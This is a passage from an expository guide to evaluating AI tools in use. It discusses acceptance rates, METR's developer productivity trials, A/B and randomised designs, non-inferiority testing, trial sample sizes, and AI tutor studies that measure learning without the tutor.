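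Noise makes any relation between teachers' scores and students' clicks harder to detect. The teachers' agreement on overall quality was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha. Coyne and colleagues think some of the disagreement was about teaching, since teachers stood by their scores and gave reasons. If we treat 0.45 as the reliability of one teacher's score, and students' clicks are no more reliable, two measures of the same quality would correlate at most at about 0.45. Accuracy also varied little. Teachers judged about 96 per cent of the 295 comments in this comparison factually correct, which left only a dozen or so for testing whether students dislike false ones.

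Two other results suggest that students' and teachers' judgements overlap. The students' like rates put the systems in the same order as the teachers' scores on the balanced sample, though with three systems this would happen by chance one time in six. Every student who gave a written reason for a dislike complained that the comment was wrong or highlighted the wrong words, and teachers would mark a comment down for either fault.

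One calculation supports Coyne and colleagues. Template comments got lower scores from teachers and a larger share of dislikes from students. This alone would make disliked comments score about 0.15 points lower on average, half of the observed difference, even if students couldn't tell good comments from bad within a system. So the evidence that students and teachers agree about individual comments is also weak.

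The study can't show whether it measured two different qualities or measured one quality badly. A better test would have students rate a random selection of comments, including some they would normally skip, and have several teachers grade each one. Coyne and colleagues make no claim about learning because, as they acknowledge, they had no tests before and after the course and no comparison group.

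### Accepting a suggestion

Many writing assistants insert a suggestion at the press of a key, so developers can also track how often users accept suggestions. *CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) provides a well-documented early example, a dataset of 1,445 sessions in which 63 online workers wrote stories and essays with GPT-3. The writers accepted suggestions 72.3 per cent of the time. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but acceptance rates for newer assistants can be misread in the same ways as this one.

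The acceptance rate depends heavily on the interface. Writers saw suggestions only when they pressed the tab key, so they were already looking for help, and they could choose one of the five shown. If the rate counts requests, as it seems to, writers took at most about 14 per cent of the individual suggestions they saw. If each suggestion independently had about a 23 per cent chance of being good enough, at least one of the five would be good enough about 72 per cent of the time. A product that shows one unrequested suggestion at a time would probably have a far lower rate with the same model.

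The instructions also pushed the rate up. Lee and colleagues paid the writers $2.50 a session and told them to collaborate with the system for at least ten minutes, so even a writer who found GPT-3 useless had a reason to accept some suggestions. The acceptance rate was also higher for stories (75.7 per cent) than for argumentative essays (67.6 per cent). If a product's users switch from essays to stories, its acceptance rate may rise even if the model hasn't improved.

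A suggestion counted as "accepted" once the writer selected it from the list, even if the writer later deleted it. One writer reported using a sentence and then having to correct the spelling of "emminent". A writer could also dismiss all five suggestions and still take an idea from one of them, so acceptance can understate a tool's influence as well as overstate it.

None of this shows whether the writing got better. Sessions with more accepted suggestions produced longer texts (a correlation of 0.48), but length is a poor measure of an essay's quality, and writers may have asked for more help because they had more to write. The share of the text that people wrote themselves had almost no correlation with their satisfaction (0.1 for stories and 0.0 for essays) but a modest one with their feeling that the text was their own (0.3 for both). A developer who gets writers to accept more suggestions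 may therefore make them feel less like authors. Lee and colleagues use these correlations to suggest hypotheses, which they say would take experiments to test.

Researchers still measure quality by acceptance. *MindCopilot* (2026) breaks the decision to accept a suggestion into steps and checks the result against experts' judgements of about 1,200 suggestions. This is an improvement in one respect, because the experts judged whether the writer should accept the suggestion. But it also turns acceptance into an expert rating of stored outputs, which has the limits described in the section on testing the model alone.

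### Feeling faster

The programming trial mentioned earlier is the best-known warning against relying on users' own reports of how much a tool helped them, although asking them directly seems to avoid these problems. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial in the first half of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks in advance, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

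Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24 per cent. After hours of using the tools, they still estimated that AI had cut the time by 20 per cent, but it had actually increased the time by 19 per cent.

The developers reported their own task times, so the trial doesn't show that self-reports are worthless. Their forecasts for individual tasks were also fairly good, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual time. People are much better at estimating how long a job took than how long it would have taken without AI, since they never do the same job both ways. The developers also accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's outputs and spent 9 per cent of their time checking or cleaning them up, which may be easy to forget after a tool has written a page of code in seconds. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is a good reason to like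 a tool even if it saves no time.

People can also underrate a system that helps them. Yang describes an experiment by Shaikh and colleagues (2024) in which people practised resolving conflicts with a simulated opponent. They became better at handling a real conflict than people who got only written training, but their confidence fell further. An evaluator therefore can't subtract a standard amount from self-reported benefits. (Students' beliefs about their own learning raise similar problems, which a later section covers.)

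#### METR's later results

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI (95 per cent confidence interval: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new recruits took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

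METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of selection. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that people submit, and the missing people and tasks are probably those that AI speeds up most, so the true gain is probably larger than the estimate. A participant in the first trial describes a similar habit in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, so that trial may also have somewhat exaggerated the slowdown it found.

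METR then tried several other methods, and the answers vary widely.

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 349 technical workers, early 2026 | Median of 3 times faster, but only 1.4 to 2 times as much value | About 2 per cent of people emailed responded; no check against measured work |
| 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven METR staff, January 2026 | Tasks took 1.5 to 13 times less time than a model's estimate for unaided work | The sessions cover only tasks that staff chose to give to AI |
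| Fixed research task, November 2026 | Newer model about 1.8 times faster than an older one | No group without AI |

In the survey, METR (2026) asked about value separately from speed because people may use AI to quickly do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one. Three questions meant to measure value gave medians from 1.4 to 2, so the wording alone made a large difference. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

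The session records capture what people did rather than what they remember doing. But they contain no unaided work, so a language model had to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. METR (2026) treats the result as a soft upper limit on the true benefit.

The newest method deals with selection by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone had AI, people had less reason to decline to take part, but the pilot also can't measure uplift as we have defined it.

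Other research on programmers also finds that opinions are more favourable than measurements. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, finds that positive results are most common for perceived productivity, while objective measures and statistical tests give more neutral and negative results. Users can also be satisfied with a tool while reporting that it saves them little time. Of 2,898 engineers surveyed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86 per cent were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but about 60 per cent reported saving less than an hour. The satisfied engineers may have valued something other than time, or the time they saved may have been enough.

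### Reach, drop-off and faults

Usage records are good evidence of reach, meaning how many of the intended users actually use the system. The most useful number in the English course may be the 49.76 per cent who never opened the feedback. Better comments could not have helped those students, so the developers had good reason to ask them why before rewriting any prompts. (Non-users also dilute the measured effect of a system, which matters for the trials in the next section.)

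Records can also show when people stop using a system, as long as the evaluator follows the same group from the start. Suppose 100 students get an essay tool, and half use it once a week and half three times, for an average of two. By the end of term, 40 of the light users have stopped using it. Total use has fallen from 200 sessions a week to 160, but the average among active users has risen to 2.7, which could be mistaken for growing enthusiasm. Dividing by the original 100 students gives an average of 1.6, which reflects the decline.

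Complaints are useful for finding faults. In the English course, 20 of the 45 dislikes came with a report that the comment was wrong. A developer should read all 20 and add the real errors to the stored tests that every new version has to pass. But the number of reports doesn't show how many comments were wrong, because students never viewed most of the comments and rated very few of those they did. To estimate the error rate, someone has to check a random sample of comments, as the teachers did.

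Some problems with an AI tool show up only in the records of people who don't use it themselves but work with its output. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes activity data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual output had gone up, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster. Without a comparison group, these data can't prove that AI was the cause, but they are a good reason to check how a tool affects people other than its user. A school should similarly check whether teachers now spend longer marking essays that students wrote with AI.

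Finally, these records can help an evaluator decide what to test in a trial. In the English course, teachers valued explanations highly, but students liked the comments almost as much without them. If explanations help students avoid the same error in their next essay, the teachers are right and the likes are misleading. Otherwise, the shorter template comments may be good enough. Collecting more likes would not settle this, but a trial could if it kept each student on one system for the whole course and ended with an unaided essay.

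## Choosing a comparison for a system in use

A trial like that compares two versions of a tool. Evaluators can also compare a tool with no tool, with whatever people did before, or with a human expert, depending on what they want to learn. They also have to decide how to form the groups, for which there are four common designs.

| Design | Who provides the comparison | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
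|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Other people, assigned by chance, over the same period | That keener people chose the tool; that everybody improved anyway | Chance; bias from people who drop out; results in other places |
| A/B test | Other users of the same live product, assigned by chance to another version | The same | Effects that the product doesn't record |
| Before-and-after study | The same people at an earlier date | That users were always faster or better than other people | Anything else that changed in the meantime |
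| Observation without a comparison | Nobody | Some claims about the tool itself, such as "it never makes mistakes" | What would have happened without it |

Of the 45 impact evaluations that Reiter found in the ACL Anthology, 37 were A/B tests, six had no comparison, one was a before-and-after study, and one was a clinical trial. The clinical trial was STOP, the test of stop-smoking letters described in the first section.

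### A randomised trial of letters to smokers

*Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001) reports the main results of the STOP trial, which randomly assigned smokers from six general practices in Aberdeen to receive a tailored letter, a standard letter or a thank-you note. The standard letter was essentially what the software produced from a blank copy of the smokers' questionnaire, so comparing the two letters isolates the effect of tailoring.

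| After six months | Tailored letter | Standard letter | Thank-you note |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 857 | 846 | 850 |
| Confirmed to have quit | 3.5% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| Respondents who remembered a letter about quitting | 64% | 46% | 21% |
| Respondents who kept the letter | 29% | 19% | – |

Thirty people quit smoking after receiving a tailored letter. Judging by the thank-you group, about 22 of them would have quit anyway. People who were already determined to stop were equally likely to be assigned to any group, and a rise in cigarette prices would have affected all three.

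The tailored letters did better on the measures that a developer could most easily have collected. More people remembered them and more people kept them, yet they produced no more quitters than the standard letter. (Memory is a doubtful measure in any case, since a fifth of the people who got no letter about quitting remembered one.)

Lennox and colleagues also checked the main outcome with saliva tests, which confirmed only 89 of the 154 people who said they had stopped. Most of the others had started again before the nurse could take a sample, refused to give one, or could not be reached. The researchers counted anyone who didn't answer the follow-up as a smoker. This rule is common and cautious, but only about 76 per cent of the people who got letters replied, compared with 83 per cent of the thank-you group. If some of the people who didn't reply had quit, the trial slightly understates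 what the letters achieved.

### An A/B test of translations

An A/B test applies the same logic inside a working product. *Measuring the behavioral impact of machine translation quality improvements with A/B testing* (Russell and Gillespie, 2016) describes one at Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. Etsy's general-purpose translation system translated "clutch" as the car part, but on Etsy the word nearly always means a purse, so the company customised an English-to-French system using its own listings.

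For 66 days, French-reading visitors who asked for a translation of a product description or a review got either the old system (43,306 visitors) or the new one (44,800). The assignment depended on the visitor's browser, so returning visitors saw the same system. With the new system, the share of visits that included a purchase was 8.7 per cent higher in relative terms (95 per cent confidence interval: 2.6 to 14.8). Etsy did not publish the underlying rates, but if 2 per cent of visits with the old system had included a purchase, the figure for the new one would be about 2.2 per cent.

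A busy shopping season can't explain the gain, because both groups shopped in the same 66 days. But Etsy tracked only purchases, items added to the basket and pages viewed. A translation that made the goods sound better than they were might raise all three, and the results would not show whether buyers were disappointed.

Etsy also had three customised systems but tested only one of them on visitors. The system with the best BLEU score, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation, did no better than the old system when bilingual raters compared the two. Etsy chose the raters' favourite for the visitor test, although it had the lowest BLEU score of the three. It is unknown whether the other two would have led to more sales.

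### A before-and-after study of consultation notes

Moramarco's study of consultation notes compared clinicians with themselves. As Reiter describes it, Moramarco calculated how long 20 clinicians took to write notes before they had the software, and how long the same clinicians took to edit its drafts over seven months of real consultations. Editing took 9 per cent less time. A careful check of 20 notes of each kind found slightly fewer mistakes in the edited ones, so the time saved did not seem to come from carelessness. Twenty notes of each kind are too few to show much about rare but serious errors.

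This design rules out the possibility that the tool merely attracted fast writers, but a new template, a quieter season or seven more months of practice could still explain the improvement. Changes like these can be as large as the effect of the tool. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review of "AI scribes" (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note), reports a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users cut their time on notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, also about 9 per cent. But physicians in the same setting who didn't use the scribe went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. Subtracting their change leaves a saving of 0.2 minutes, or about 4 per cent.

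A before-and-after study is much better with a second group that never gets the tool. Subtracting the second group's change from the first group's assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the tool. This is easier to believe if their times were moving in parallel before the tool was introduced.

Clinicians can also choose which notes to write with the tool. *User-Driven Research of Medical Note Generation Software* (2022) reports on five clinicians who tried a drafting system in live practice. At first they all ignored its drafts. By the end they all copied at least part of them, but all went back to taking notes by hand in difficult consultations. If Moramarco's clinicians did the same, the edited notes came from easier consultations than the manual ones, and this difference alone could produce a 9 per cent saving.

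### Observation without a comparison

Reiter's example of this design is a system by Nygaard and colleagues (2024) that alerts credit officers to news about companies that have borrowed money. People classified 3,500 of its alerts, and 23 per cent contained new information, so the system does more than repeat what officers already know. Officers would still read about three useless alerts for each useful one. A bank can't tell from these figures whether its officers make better decisions with the alerts, or whether they would have seen the same news the next morning.

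Reiter thinks evaluators may only be able to observe a system that does something nobody did before. That seems too pessimistic here, since the bank could withhold the alerts for a randomly chosen half of its borrowers and see whether officers are slower to notice trouble with those borrowers.

### Better than what?

STOP compared tailored letters with two alternatives, and the results point in opposite directions. People who got a tailored letter were 35 per cent more likely to quit than people who got a thank-you note, but 20 per cent less likely than people who got the standard letter. Either difference could be due to chance, though the first is close to the wider evidence. *Study protocol for iQuit in Practice*, which describes a later trial, cites a review of 25 trials in which tailored materials made quitting 31 per cent more likely overall. The evidence was strongest in comparisons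 with no intervention, but it also suggested some advantage over standard materials, so STOP doesn't settle whether tailoring can ever help. It does show why a health service that already sends a standard letter should not buy a tailoring system just because it works better than sending nothing.

When a tool is compared with nothing, the measured benefit also includes the effect of any extra time and attention that comes with the tool. Students who get an AI tutor and an extra half-hour of maths a week would probably learn more even if they used a textbook instead of the tutor.

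As with tests of a single task, a buyer usually needs a comparison with usual practice, and the evaluator should record what that practice was. Usual revision may be a photocopied worksheet in one school and a good quiz app in another. Comparing a tool with its predecessor is right for deciding whether to upgrade, as at Etsy, but both versions might be worse than no tool.

A trial can include more than one of these comparisons. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of working for two months. Compared with usual practice, Nabla cut the time spent on notes by 9.5 per cent, while DAX cut it by 1.7 per cent, which could easily be chance. A significant result for one scribe and a non-significant result for the other don't establish a difference between the two.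 The preprint *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compares them directly and puts Nabla 7.8 per cent ahead, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 15.5, so its advantage may be large or close to zero.

### Showing that a tool is no worse

When the comparison is a human expert, the AI often doesn't have to do better. A school might be happy with an AI tutor that teaches as well as a person at a tenth of the price. But a non-significant difference isn't enough to show that the two teach equally well, especially in a small trial.

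An equivalence test addresses this problem. Before seeing any results, the evaluator decides how large a difference would have to be to matter. The two options count as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin. If the evaluator cares only whether the new option is worse, a non-inferiority test checks just that side of the margin.

The STOP results show the difference between "no better" and "equivalent". The tailored letters' quit rate was 0.9 percentage points below the standard letter's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 points below to 1.0 above. A health service that needed tailoring to add at least 2 points could therefore reject this system. One that would pay for an extra half a point could not rule out a gain of that size, although it would have little reason to expect one.

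Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a non-inferiority test against human experts. They randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and helped them spot suspicious areas. Radiologists who did less reading could miss more cancers, so the main outcome was interval cancers, which screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

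The margin was 20 per cent. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI passed. With a margin of 15 per cent it would have failed on the same data, which is why researchers have to choose the margin in advance. The trial has not shown that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

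### Early and late outcomes

The Swedish researchers could count the cancers found at screening long before they could count interval cancers, the ones that appeared afterwards. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the detected cancers in March 2025, and the interval cancer results followed in January 2026.

The early measure is encouraging, since screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. Combined with the interval cancer rates, these percentages imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers with AI and about 260 without it, in groups of roughly 53,000 women each.

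There were about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 instead of 93), and even the favourable end of the confidence interval allows a fall of only about 33. If those 80 or so extra cancers had all been about to cause symptoms, the fall should have been about 80. Most of them were probably slower-growing cancers that would have been found at a later screening, or perhaps never. Finding them early may still save lives, but it may also mean treating some women who didn't need it.

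The number of cancers detected is therefore a surrogate, and it rose by nearly a third while the later measure, interval cancers, showed a much smaller and uncertain improvement. Interval cancers are themselves a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, which take even longer to count. Evaluators of AI tutors face the same choice between practice scores this week and exam scores next summer. The early measure is worth collecting because it can reveal serious harm in time to stop the trial, but evaluators should state beforehand which measure will determine their conclusion.

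### People who never open the tool

Physicians in the randomised scribe trial used Nabla in only 29.5 per cent of their visits. The 9.5 per cent saving is an average over all their notes, including those they wrote without it. This is analysis by assignment, or "intention to treat", which keeps all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they do afterwards.

Leaving out people who ignored the tool spoils the comparison, even though the tool can't have helped them. Suppose a school randomly gives half its students an essay tool that has no effect. In both groups, half of the students are keen and average 70 marks, while the rest average 60. Only the keen ones open the tool. Comparing users with everyone in the other group gives 70 against 65, so the tool appears to add 5 marks. Both full groups average 65, so comparing them as assigned correctly shows no effect.

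Something similar may have happened at the University of Chicago, where clinicians volunteered to try an AI scribe. Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, found that clinicians who used it in more than 80 per cent of appointments cut their median time on notes by 3.7 minutes, while the lightest users saved no time. But before they had the scribe, the heaviest users spent 10.5 minutes per appointment on notes, compared with 7.8 minutes for the middle groups, so they also had more time to save.

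Pearlman and colleagues then compared all 125 users with 478 non-users, weighting the two groups to match on specialty, experience, earlier time on notes and several other characteristics. They found a saving of 15.9 per cent. The weighting improves on a plain comparison, but it can't balance characteristics nobody recorded, such as enthusiasm for new software. The analysis also left out clinicians who signed up but never used the scribe. We can't say how much of the gap between this result and the randomised trial's comes from selection, because the products and hospitals differ too.

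Dividing the average effect on everyone assigned to a tool by the fraction who used it gives the average effect on users. If the essay tool raises the average of everyone assigned to it by 1 mark, and half of them use it, the average effect on users is 1 / 0.5 = 2 marks. This works only if the comparison group couldn't get the tool and being offered it had no effect on students who didn't use it. Etsy avoided most of the difficulty by counting only visitors who had asked for a translation, because they asked before seeing either system's output.

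A developer may want to measure the effect on users, to learn whether the tool is worth using. A school that buys licences for everyone should mostly care about the effect by assignment, because it also pays for the students who never log in.

### How many people a trial needs

Non-use makes trials much bigger. For two equal groups and an outcome such as an essay mark, the usual formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

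where d is the true effect in SDs. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. An effect of 0.2 SD needs about 392 people per group. If half of the students never open the tool, as in the essay-feedback course, the average effect falls to 0.1 SD. The formula squares the effect, so the trial now needs four times as many people, or about 1,570 per group.

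Schools often can't assign students one by one, because a teacher can't easily run a lesson for half the class. Assigning whole classes is simpler and stops students from sharing the tool with the comparison group. But classmates have the same teacher and often similar ability, so 25 students from one class provide less information than 25 students from different classes. The number of students has to rise by a factor called the design effect:

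design effect = 1 + (class size − 1) × ICC

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With classes of 25 and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4.

| | Students per group, assigned one by one | Students per group, assigned by class | Classes per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone opens the tool (0.2 SD) | 392 | 1,333 | 54 |
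| Half never open it (0.1 SD) | 1,568 | 5,331 | 214 |

With an ICC of 0.2, the design effect would be 5.8. Using bigger classes hardly reduces the number of classes needed. In the first row, even classes of unlimited size would not bring the requirement below about 39 classes per group.

Testing students before the trial is one of the cheapest ways to reduce the number of students it needs. If scores on the first test have a correlation of 0.7 with scores on the final one, they account for about half of the variation (0.7² = 0.49). A trial that assigns students individually then needs about 200 per group instead of 392. Getting more students to open the tool would also help, but a trial that uses constant reminders will measure the combined effect of the tool and the reminders.

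The formula depends on a guess about the comparison group, and a wrong guess can leave a trial too small. When Lennox and colleagues planned STOP, they expected 8 per cent of the comparison group to quit and wanted to detect a rise to 13 per cent, which takes 590 people per group. They recruited about 850 per group. But only 2.6 per cent of the comparison group quit, and the best result was 4.4 per cent. Reliably detecting a difference that small would have taken more than 1,600 people per group. Their conclusion that the standard letter works is therefore less certain than it sounds (p = 0.07), even though the letter looked like very good value at £89 or less for each extra person who quit.

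### Models that change before the trial ends

Women entered the Swedish trial in 2021 and 2022, and the main result came out in 2026. A school could reasonably object that after so long a trial of an AI tutor, nobody would still be using the version tested.

Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, propose short randomised trials that teachers run themselves and repeat as the product changes. They tried this with Medly, an AI tutor for GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at about 16. Medly sets practice questions and marks pupils' written answers. An online platform handled the random assignment and the analysis, so teachers needed no statistical training. Teachers ran 39 trials in biology, chemistry and physics, and each pupil took part in one subject.

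After a first test, the platform randomly assigned each pupil to Medly or to revising the same topic with anything else they liked. Both groups were meant to revise for about half an hour a week for four weeks. Some comparison pupils used other digital products, so the trial compared Medly with a fairly good version of usual practice.

When pupils were compared by the group they were assigned to, those in the Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 on the final test, against 11.39 for the others. That is an effect of 0.33 SD (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48), which is large for about two hours of revision. The estimates were 0.31 SD in physics, 0.32 in chemistry and 0.52 in biology, but the differences between subjects could be due to chance.

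The main weakness is that only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test took the second. The comparison group lost 33.2 per cent of its pupils and the Medly group 27.7 per cent. If the pupils missing from the Medly group were like those who stayed, the pupils missing from the comparison group would have had to average about 19 marks to cancel the effect. That is a full SD above the comparison pupils who stayed, which seems unlikely. A smaller difference between the missing pupils in the two groups could still have inflated the result.

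The results also call for caution because Medly paid for the evaluation and supplied the schools, which were already using its platform. AI marked the tests and the pupils' own teachers checked the marks, but an independent marker who didn't know each pupil's group would have been safer. The test covered one topic straight after four weeks of practice on it, so it doesn't show what pupils will remember in the summer. Pupils who answered more questions on Medly also scored higher, but Harrison and colleagues rightly don't attribute this to the extra questions, since keen pupils would probably do both.

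Harrison and colleagues have run only one round of trials so far, though they argue for repeating it with later versions. More rounds would be better at showing whether Medly still works than whether it has improved. A second round of the same size would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 0.3 SD in the effect, so an update would have to nearly double or nearly eliminate the benefit before anyone could be confident that something had changed. A better way to compare two versions would be to assign pupils to one or the other in the same trial, as Etsy did with its translations, but that would need a lot of pupils if the versions were similar.

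An old trial of an AI tutor can still be useful after the supplier changes the model. Harrison and colleagues distinguish the underlying software, which may change every month, from what the tutor does with pupils, which changes more slowly and includes finding their errors and giving them practice on weak areas. If the new version does the same things and passes the same stored tests, the old trial is still decent evidence about it. If the tutor has started giving full solutions on request, a school should want a new trial even if the model is the same.

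Short trials can't replace long ones when the outcome takes a long time to appear. A four-week trial can't show whether pupils who revise with an AI tutor for two years do better in their exams. A recent four-week trial may be enough if a school can cancel the purchase next term. A decision to replace human tutoring across a country would justify waiting for the exam results, and the trial should record each change to the tutor.

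## Measuring whether an AI tutor makes students learn

A large, well-run trial of an AI tutor can fail to show whether students learned if they could use the tutor on the scored problems, because a correct answer may have come from the student or the tutor. Scores from assisted practice support the fourth claim in the earlier table, that people do better while using the system. Supporting the fifth claim, that people learn, requires testing students without the tutor.

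Help can also get in the way of learning. Practice is useful partly because the student has to try a method, see it fail and work out why. A tutor that supplies the next step raises the practice score but does some of that work for the student. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of the research, warns that students who use AI to avoid this effort may remember less and develop weaker reasoning skills.

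Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 to program, some of them with an AI that writes code. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) summarises the results. Learners with the AI did 1.67 SD better during training, but there was no detectable difference between the groups on an unaided test straight afterwards. A week later, the AI group was 0.41 SD better at modifying code without help, though this difference was only marginally significant.

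The choice of unaided test therefore matters too.

| Task, without the AI | What else could explain a good score |
|---|---|
| The same problem again, straight after help | Remembering the answer |
| A similar problem on the same day | Repeating the steps while they are fresh |
| A similar problem weeks later | Knowing the method, but not when to use it |
| A new kind of problem weeks later | Extra revision in between |

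The last of these is usually the best evidence for a school, because exams come months after the lessons and seldom repeat the practice questions. It is also the test where an effect is hardest to find, because students forget and a broad test includes much that the tutor never covered. The trial therefore needs more students.

### Plain GPT-4 and GPT-4 with a tutoring prompt

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two AI tutors in maths lessons at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 per cent of the term's maths. Each session had three parts:

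1. The teacher reviewed a topic and solved an example on the board.
2. Students practised on problems that their teachers had written. Depending on their class, they used a tutor called GPT Base, one called GPT Tutor, or only their books and notes.
3. Everyone took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

Both tutors ran on GPT-4 and had the same chat window. GPT Base was much like ChatGPT, with instructions to help the student solve the current problem. GPT Tutor's instructions also included the correct solution, common student mistakes, and an order to give hints without revealing the answer.

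The researchers assigned whole classes to the three groups. The comparison was fair because the school had already divided students into ordinary classes at random. The main analysis leaves out honours classes. Practice and exam marks both counted towards students' grades, so students had a reason to try hard at both. Independent graders marked the work.

Here are the results in marks out of 100. The figures for the two tutors are the no-AI average plus the estimated effect, which adjusts for students' earlier grades.

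| | Practice | Exam | Effect on practice | Effect on exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 | – | – |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 | +0.48 SD | −0.19 SD |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | +1.26 SD | −0.01 SD |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48 per cent but lowered exam marks by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks but left exam marks almost unchanged. A supplier that tracked only practice marks would have reported that both tools were successful.

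The 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT Base's effect on the exam runs from about −0.35 to −0.04 SD, so the harm could be substantial or slight. For GPT Tutor it runs from about −0.11 to 0.08 SD. A school that considers differences of up to 0.15 SD unimportant can therefore conclude that GPT Tutor and the textbook worked about equally well on this exam.

Students misjudged these effects. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had done worse or learned less than the others, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. A school that asked its students whether the tutor had helped them learn would have got the wrong answer for both versions.

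#### Why the plain version did harm

Exam marks may have been lower because GPT Base taught students wrong methods or because students let it do the work. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines both explanations. The researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", the message students sent most often, ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly only 51 per cent of the time.

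These errors lowered students' practice marks. On problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, it raised practice marks by about 36 points, roughly as much as GPT Tutor did. But its errors on a practice problem affected students' marks on the matching exam problem much less. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mostly used GPT Base as a "crutch", asking for solutions they should have worked out themselves.

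This is probably right, but the evidence isn't conclusive. For problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, the estimated loss in the exam was 3.5 marks, with a confidence interval from a loss of about 9 to a gain of about 2. GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base in two ways: it had the correct solutions, and it withheld them from students. A third version that had the solutions and gave them out freely would have separated the effects of these two differences.

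Whether errors or copying caused the damage matters more now, because current models seldom get high-school maths wrong. A plain chatbot would do less harm today if errors caused part of the damage, but just as much if copying caused nearly all of it, and perhaps more, because students would have less reason to check its work. Better models do not seem to have brought more learning so far. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, finds no significant difference in learning outcomes between studies that used GPT-3.5 and those that used GPT-4, although GPT-4 is better at reasoning. Both are well behind the models of late 2026, so this is only weak evidence about current tutors.

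The trial is good evidence that an AI tutor's design can change what students learn even when the model stays the same. A rubric test like the one described earlier would probably have shown that GPT Base gave away answers. GPT Tutor would have scored well on such a test, but the test could not have shown that students learned no more with GPT Tutor than with a textbook alone.

The exam came right after practice on very similar problems, so the trial did not measure retention or the ability to solve new kinds of problems. The trial also took place in one school and one subject, under supervision, for about six hours in total. Students who use a chatbot every evening for a year might learn to use it better, or come to rely on it more.

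### AI that advises a human tutor

An AI can also help students indirectly, by advising their human tutors. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested such a tool with the staff of FEV Tutor, a company that teaches maths to schoolchildren by online chat. When a child makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button to see three suggested replies, based on how experienced teachers handle such mistakes. The tutor can send or edit one, ask for a different strategy, or ignore them all.

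The researchers randomly assigned 900 tutors to have the tool or to work as usual. Of these, 783 taught children in the study, which ran for about seven weeks in spring 2024. The 1,013 children were in grades 3 to 6 in a school district in the southern United States and had scored below grade level in maths.

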